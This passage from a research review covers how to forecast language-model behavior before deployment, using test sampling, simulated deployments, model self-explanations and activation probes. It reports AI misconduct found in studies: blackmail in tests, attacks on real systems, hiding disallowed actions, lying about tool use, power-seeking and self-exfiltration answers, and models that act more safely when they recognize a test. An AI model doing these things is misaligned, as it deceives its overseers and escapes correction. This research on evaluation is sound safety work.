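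Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was also trained on cases like the test. Its training brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

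Forecasts from sampled actions have this problem too. Two of the models in the table misbehave in about 1% of the dilemmas, so anyone who had only those records would make the same forecast for both. But the two models' audit results differ, and the clue to that difference is how the developer trained them.

Anthropic also tried teaching the values through text. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the texts did not target such cases. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. But these models had received different amounts and mixtures of this training, so the comparison doesn't show that a model will follow each principle it can recite.

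Other evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's work include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. The update explains research priorities and doesn't measure how often training fails to carry over. But it came seven months after the advice experiments, and by then Anthropic had been using the methods from those experiments on its released models for some time.

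The two accounts are compatible. The most obvious approach largely failed before Kutasov and colleagues found training that generalized, and their tests cover a limited set of situations. Training against specific failures can also generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The search optimized for several benchmarks at once, so ordinary training may not generalize as well.

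A forecast can reasonably rely on intended values when the model was taught the reasons for them and has passed tests that differ from its training. An airline assistant trained to respect company rules only in chats would not meet this condition, because it has to apply those rules while using tools under pressure from a customer.

A model's answers about whether it has absorbed the intended values can also depend on how the question is worded. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5, and they interpret it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. A forecaster who asks about Claude may therefore get an answer that describes the constitution more accurately than it describes the model.

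## Extrapolating from sampled actions

Suppose a developer runs the returns-desk assistant 1,000 times and it never grants a forbidden refund. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but a rate close to that would still produce about 3,000 forbidden refunds in a million runs. The bound after $n$ clean runs is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

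The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that later customers resemble the tested ones. Suppose the 1,000 runs are ten repeats with each of 100 customers, and the assistant always gives in to 2% of customers. There is still a 13% chance that it gives in during none of the runs, because the sample may contain none of those customers. The developer therefore learns little about untested customers by repeating the same tests.

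### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from tests that found no failures by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 can look safe when someone runs it once.

The method first measures this probability $p$ for every query in the test set and converts it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. According to extreme value theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which the tail follows a straight line:

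$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

They fit $a$ (which is negative) and $b$ to the ten highest scores, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back with $p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$.

The line implies that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000. Running each test query once would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces a failure one time in ten.

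Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They made most forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries influence its forecast of the extreme scores. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

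| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each query runs once (from 1,000 test queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

A factor of 50 is a large error, though many of the probabilities were tiny. The tail method forecast the highest probability to within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the tail method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

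Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also generated 100,000 system prompts that assign a model a job and a personality, and measured how often it chose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere (self-exfiltration). The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no tested prompt has pushed the rate of such answers past 50%. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

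The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. A large deployment would require extending the line beyond that range, where nobody has checked it. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, so the method predicts behavior only on more of the same kind of input. It could use the assistant's responses to 1,000 insistent customers at the returns desk to forecast its worst response to 100,000 such customers, but not to forecast what it will do at the airline. The developer could sample the assistant on generated stand-in scenarios, but the forecast would then depend on how closely those scenarios resemble the ones at the airline.

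### Finding examples of a rare failure

A developer needs examples of a failure, not just a forecast of how often it will occur, to see what it will look like and judge whether it could spread to other situations. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, ordinary sampling takes about that many runs to find each example. Pushing the model toward the behavior, for instance with a special system prompt, takes fewer runs, but the resulting failures may be unlike those that occur naturally.

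Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how unlike they are. The researchers sampled a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and picked out real examples of behaviors that a text search can find, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. They built 21 tasks, with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and compared the real examples with those from cheaper methods. One measure is the average, over real failures $y$, of

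$$\log\frac{p_S(y)}{q_S(y)}$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of $y$ among the model's natural failures and $q_S$ its probability among the failures the cheaper method produces.

In one task, the model explains the phrase "get sandbagged" and very occasionally swears. The best of many system prompts written by a language model scored 25 on this measure, which means it made real failures tens of billions of times too unlikely, as a geometric mean. Training the model on real examples lowered the score to 3, or about 20 times too unlikely, but took 3.7 million model calls instead of 19,000. In the samples Xun and colleagues print, the naturally occurring profanity appears within an attempted explanation, while adding a vector to the model's internal activations produced mostly gibberish.

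None of the methods both used little compute and closely matched the real distribution. Those that required no training were also far from it on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. A developer who studies failures obtained by prompting can thus learn that the model is capable of them, but should be careful about inferring when they will occur. The benchmark keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't test forecasts for new tasks.

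### Learning to forecast from one record

Another task is to predict from a single run whether the model would do the same thing again. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each question, then trained a copy of it to read the record of one run (the question, the reasoning and the answer) and predict how often the other runs would give the same answer. Another forecaster predicted how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. In the airline example, the first would estimate whether the assistant would grant the same request again, and the second whether it granted the request because the customer mentioned a sick child.

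With Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the trained forecasters' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with measured consistency and 0.65 with the effect of removing parts of the question. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same records but no special training, reached 0.27 and 0.52. The trained forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

The forecasters did much worse on unfamiliar material. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for another target model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on two of three datasets, then tested them on the third before and after briefly training them on it.

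| Held-out dataset | Effect of removing text: before, after | Consistency of answers: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.37, 0.64 | 0.24, 0.54 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.45, 0.66 | 0.01, 0.44 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.65, 0.85 | 0.12, 0.19 |

The "before" results apply to a task that nobody has run, because the extra training requires many runs of the target model on the new dataset. In those results, forecasts of consistency barely transferred to new datasets, while forecasts of the effect of removing text transferred moderately well. All three datasets consist of questions with checkable answers, and Levy and colleagues say they haven't established that the forecasters work on substantially different tasks.

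The reasoning also mattered less than one would expect from the design when forecasting the effect of removing text. A forecaster that saw only the question and answer reached 0.71, compared with 0.72 when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning helped much more when forecasting consistency, raising the correlation from 0.32 to 0.57.

### Comparing a model with others that have done the task

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) forecast a model's performance without running it as an agent. They collected 500 records of two models doing household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. For each of the 10,388 steps, they measured how likely each of 100 open models was to take the recorded action. They took the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracted each model's average, which gave every model a position on a map.

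Subtracting the average removes differences in general confidence. If model A gives two recorded actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.1, both give the first action four times the probability of the second, so they have the same position. Model C, which gives them 0.2 and 0.8, is far from both.

To forecast a model's success rate on a task, the researchers used the results of the other 99 models, for example by averaging the results of the models nearest to it on the map. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured success rates. The models' positions on the map all come from ALFWorld records, so the last three rows show whether those positions are useful outside ALFWorld.

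| Tasks to forecast | From model size | From nearest models on the map | From map position and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ALFWorld tasks | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (other text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (using web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

These are real tests on new kinds of tasks, and the map helped on two of the three. But the method, like a cross-model mean, works only for tasks that other models have already done.

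Success rates also don't show how a model acts. Fujikawa and colleagues therefore compared action sequences and found that models near each other on the map tended to act alike. In ALFWorld, this was still true after they accounted for success rates and model size, but elsewhere the remaining similarity was weak or absent. The distances are informative only for models fairly close together. Calculating a model's position requires the probability it gives to actions it didn't choose, so developers of closed models can do it but outsiders usually can't.

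### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared some of its forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another one. Their forecast was the share of new answers that broke a rule. OpenAI published early forecasts of this kind in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs before other safeguards.

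Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, such as sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had changed the method after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In cases where it could also be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

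Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably comes from some kinds of misbehavior always being more common than others, since assuming that each rate would stay the same also predicted well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Sampling was therefore most useful for detecting changes from one model to the next.

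Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was of how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

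In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. At that sample size, a failure must occur in about 0.003% of answers to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Their forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tool use, such as misreporting what the model has completed, than for the others. Old chats contain little tool use, so this is fairly direct evidence that forecasts get worse when the situation differs in kind from the sample.

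Simulating agents is harder because the result of each action depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to copies of the original code and earlier tool results. When another model was asked to tell real records from simulated ones, it did little better than guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, since outside users give the model different work.

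### When the model recognizes a test

More runs reduce sampling error, but they can't correct for a model that acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose it treats a share $s$ of tests and a share $d$ of real cases as tests. Let its failure rate be $f_t$ when it thinks it is in a test and $f_r$ when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

$$\text{tested rate} - \text{real rate} = (s-d)(f_t - f_r)$$

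Suppose the assistant recognizes 60% of tests and never mistakes a real customer for a test. If it never fails when it suspects a test but fails 2% of the time otherwise, it will fail 0.8% of tests, compared with 2% of interactions with real customers. If it recognizes every test, the tests contain no information about $f_r$. This is an instance of the theoretical result that records from one condition can't guarantee behavior in another.

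Models can often tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional test and only about 5% of the records from real use. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so they also checked its reasoning. It reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. In the simulated deployments, each measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

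The effect of test awareness on behavior is less predictable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that changing a model's awareness of being tested shifts its safety-relevant behavior by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, which would make forecasts from those tests too optimistic. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of test awareness. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Applying the same correction for test awareness to every behavior would therefore be wrong for some of them.

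Forecasters can measure how much a model's behavior changes when a prompt looks like a test by giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in that resemblance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses the absolute difference between the two results, such as refusal rates. This works only if the model doesn't also classify the prompt meant to look real as a test.

Checking whether a model mentions being tested isn't enough to determine whether it recognizes a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses such mentions to identify unrealistic tests, but warns that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activations of all six models studied contained information that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue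 an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

A perfect test score can be hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. This weakens the forecast that Astra will respect such limits in real use, though it doesn't show that Astra would have attacked the target if it hadn't reasoned about grading. OpenAI cautions that the absence of attacks is limited evidence about other tasks.

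Using real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test, but it limits the forecast to situations that have already occurred. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A developer therefore probably has no logs of these tasks to extrapolate from and would have to use tests instead. These are the tests a model is most likely to recognize, because the task itself gives it good reason to suspect one, even if the files and tools are realistic.

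## What explanations and internal measurements add to observed actions

Suppose the returns-desk assistant grants a forbidden refund and explains that the customer had a sick child. A forecaster who trusts this explanation will predict that the assistant would have refused if the customer had not had a sick child. If the developer also recorded the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes, they might show what the decision depended on.

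Researchers usually test explanations, and sometimes internal measurements, by measuring how much they improve the accuracy of predictions about a model's answers. A predictor (a person or another language model) sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. The predictor then tries again with the explanation or measurement added.

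### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines counterfactual simulatability for language models. A reader sees a model's answer to one question and its explanation of that answer, then predicts how the model would answer other questions, or concludes that they can't tell. A good explanation is general, meaning that it teaches the reader how the model reasons about other questions, and precise, meaning that the reader's predictions match the model's actual answers.

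A model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. A reader can then predict how the model will answer if asked whether the pea is heavier. But the reader can't infer whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

A predictor can also be right without reading the explanation, just by expecting the same answer as before. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore subtract the accuracy $A$ that predictors reach without the explanation, and divide by the room for improvement:

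$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in a 62-year-old man and is then asked about the same man at 45. A predictor who saw only the diagnosis would probably expect the model to repeat it. If the model had explained that the man's age was the deciding factor, the predictor should expect it to find no heart disease at 45. If predictors are right in 80% of such cases without explanations and 86% with them, the explanations reduce the error rate from 20% to 14%, a normalized gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

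### Explanations of routine judgments

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee will soon quit. One dataset consisted of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For most datasets, the changed question was another case that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models served as predictors.

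Explanations raised average accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed 11% to 37% of the errors. They removed 36% of the errors for Qwen3-32B and 35% for Gemma 3 27B, well below the noise ceilings of 78% and 91%.

The average gain ranged from 6% on the car dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. A forecaster who inferred from these two choices that the model prefers to spare women would do better on similar dilemmas than one who believed the explanation. All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 6% to 9% of cases for most of the models checked, and in 13% to 15% for the two smallest.

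Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about its decisions that other models can't supply. They replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors, while the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36%. A model's own explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so another model could supply the information behind about nine-tenths of the gain. A forecaster without access to the model's explanations could get most of the benefit by asking a different model to explain the same answer.

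### Better predictions or just more of them

People seem to benefit less than these figures suggest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be chance given about 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

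Language models in the predictor's role appeared to gain far more, around 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But they could decline to guess, which people could not, and Hong and Roth counted every refusal as an error. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 made a prediction for 57% of the follow-ups without explanations and 91% with them, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. When it did guess, it was right 84% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. About 29 of the 33 points gained therefore came from guessing more often. Some of those extra guesses would have been right even without explanations if the model had been forced to guess.

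The type of explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then used explanations of those answers to predict how the models would answer other questions about the same passages. The models wrote some of the explanations themselves. Others listed the parts of the passage that had most influenced the answer, identified by altering the passage and measuring the effect.

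| Extra information for the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten more fluently by a language model | about 2 |
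| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Justifications written after the answer added little. These are what people usually get when they ask a model why it did something. The earlier yes-or-no study found no clear difference between such justifications and step-by-step reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

Reasoning may have improved predictions so much here partly because both questions were about the same passage. In one case, the reasoning included the point that no Office of Eastern Medicine appears in the passage, and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. Much of the reasoning's benefit was also not specific to the model that produced it. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.

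### Explanations of unexpected behavior

When asked to explain a program, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of numbers returned by the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs because the function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". After someone renamed them "a" and "b", it made this kind of mistake in only one of 30 runs.

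In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such cases. Their software runs a model on prompts that mostly come from real users. An AI agent then picks out unexpected behavior, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behavior. The predictor reads the original conversation and judges whether a particular edit will matter. An edit counts as mattering if it changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change was at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects in between.

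Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and gave the answers to five predictors of varying strength. None predicted better with these explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained both models on the results of tens of thousands of investigations to name specific causes and the edits that would confirm them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and the strong predictors already did well without them.

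Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A patient record has a fixed list of features. The changed question alters one or two of them, and a sensible explanation will probably mention the ones that matter. In an open-ended prompt, the cause can be any detail, including a parameter name that no one would think to mention. The software also selects for unexpected behavior. A model that gives ordinary good reasons for its actions will often be right about ordinary decisions, but those reasons are unlikely to explain a strange mistake.

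The two baselines also differ. Mayne and colleagues' predictors initially saw only a yes or no, so almost any reasoning gave them new information. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors saw the model's entire response, which often includes its reasons. Stronger predictors can infer more from such a response, which partly explains why explanations help them less. There must be other causes, though, because the untrained explanations didn't help even the weakest predictor. None of these studies directly compared routine and unexpected behavior, so it is hard to tell how much each difference matters. For now, an explanation seems more useful for predicting how an assistant will weigh a few obvious considerations in a refund request than for predicting when an odd failure will recur.

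Training worked better when the models only had to predict, yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behavior. After this training, they predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same conversations, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But in another test, two small models trained on the same data each predicted the other's behavior as well as their own. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign of the small advantage in self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues had measured.

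### Tools that describe a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with three tools for reading activations. One answers questions about them, one describes them in ordinary language, and one breaks them into labeled features. They scored predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that matters above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For edits to Gemma's prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with the conversation alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with each tool, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them.

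The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior but rarely connected them. Output from the tool that writes descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. The descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly leaned toward the default being the cause.

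The same kinds of tools had helped researchers find hidden behaviors in models trained on a narrow dataset, where the training leaves a trace that stands out from the prompt. But the cause of a naturally occurring behavior is typically a detail already in the prompt.

A developer who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it, without these tools. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for questions that trying an edit can't answer, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested. Their negative result is a reason for caution about using these tools to answer such questions.

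### Checking whether a model has carried out a computation

Internal measurements have done better when researchers already knew what to look for. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly on altered versions of five tasks. In one task, the model says whether an item's price lies between two limits. A simple rule for answering correctly is to check whether the price is above the lower limit, check whether it is below the upper one, and answer yes if both are true.

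To find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is below the upper limit, researchers copy part of the activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the answer in the second run then changes exactly as the rule implies, that part plays a causal role in the computation. Many other parts might correlate with correct answers without contributing to them.

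Huang and colleagues use these locations in two ways. Counterfactual simulation takes the intermediate result from a new prompt and copies it into runs on $k$ familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. One version of the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of swaps after which the model gives the answer the rule implies}}{k}$$

If the model has computed the intermediate result correctly, that result should work in almost all of the familiar runs. If it works in 9 out of 10, that suggests the answer to the new prompt is correct, while 4 out of 10 suggests it isn't.

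Value probing takes less computation because it needs no swaps once researchers know where the model stores the value. They train a simple classifier to read the stored value, for example "below the limit" or "not below the limit". On a new prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely value. A score of 0.98 means the model has stored a clear value, while 0.55 means it hasn't, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

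Huang and colleagues compared both with the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave its output, and with an ordinary probe. The probe is a classifier trained to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the activations at the last word of the prompt, whatever their role in the computation. The table shows AUC scores for some of the altered tasks.

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
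|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, with lira instead of dollars | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Working out which of two people a sentence refers to, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

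Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes tested. Scores on familiar cases are a poor guide to which method to trust. On price questions in dollars, the ordinary probe scored 0.955, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but it fell to 0.63 after the switch to lira. A probe for correctness trained on the causal features also fell, from 0.955 to 0.69, so choosing the right location was not enough by itself. Value probing was also inconsistent, and on two of the changes in the table it was no better than the ordinary probe.

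These forecasts cover new kinds of input, which the forecaster at the airline needs. But they predict whether the model's answer is correct, not its values or goals. The method shows whether the model has worked something out in the usual way, and the result matters only because the task has a right answer. The method also requires a known rule for the task. On the exam questions, which share little more than a multiple-choice format, counterfactual simulation did no better than confidence until the researchers altered the prompts.

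A comparable measurement for the airline assistant would check whether it has registered that a booking change is forbidden. If it hasn't, it will probably make the change by mistake, but even if it has, the forecaster doesn't know whether it will refuse.

### Reading preferences from activations

Gilg and colleagues looked for something closer to a value. Starting from the utilities they had fitted to a model's choices between tasks, they showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations $x$ at the end of the prompt. Using 4,000 tasks, they fitted a linear probe

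$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted utility. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and tasks that the model tends to choose lie further along it.

On tasks excluded from its training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 for Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers excluded a whole topic from training, such as mathematics or fiction, and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.87.

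Someone with only the observed choices could also try to predict utilities from the wording of the tasks. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, compared this approach with predicting utilities from Gemma's activations. On held-out topics, predictions from a small text-analysis model had a correlation of 0.35 with the utilities, while predictions from Gemma's activations had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.63 using activations from the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, so much of the predictive information was present before that training. In the later paper, a much stronger text model narrowed the gap, but activations still gave better predictions for both models studied, especially on new topics.

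The probe also tracked changes in preference. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, its choices among tasks about cheese shifted, and the probe's scores shifted with them (a correlation of about 0.95). The probe still tracked the model's choices reasonably well when two preferences conflicted, such as when a model told that it loved cheese but disliked mathematics, or the reverse, was offered a mathematics problem about cheese.

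To test whether the direction influences choices or only correlates with them, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations while the model read one task and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, the model chose a given task anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In the earlier report, intervening at a later layer shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points. Gilg and colleagues found that intervening works best at a different layer from the one where the probe predicts best. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

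The same intervention on Qwen had no comparable effect, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. A probe can therefore predict choices well on familiar kinds of tasks even when no one can show that its direction controls those choices. If Huang and colleagues' finding extends to preferences, the Qwen probe should be more likely to fail in new situations.

The hardest test so far has been a change of persona, the character that a model adopts. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's ordinary assistant persona, then applied it while Gemma played other characters, such as a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. For each character, the probe predicted preferences better than assuming they matched the assistant's. For the sadist, though, the forecast was still poor. The probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at 0.24, compared with −0.15 for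 the assistant's utilities. In the earlier report, which used a somewhat different setup, the probe's correlation for the same character was −0.16, so even the sign of the correlation seems to depend on details of the method.

Probes carried over to some extent between versions of Llama 3.1 8B that developers had fine-tuned to have different characters. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated with the new preferences at only −0.10. A probe trained on the sadist's choices reached 0.71, so the new preferences could be measured, but not with the old probe. A developer who fits a probe before further training would have to check it again afterwards.

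Training the probe on four personas instead of one, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000, raised its average correlation on personas left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71. The probe still predicts only which task a model would choose. Fitted utilities have predicted little about how well a model does a task, so measuring them more accurately would probably not help much in forecasting performance.

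## Asking and watching compared on the same evaluations

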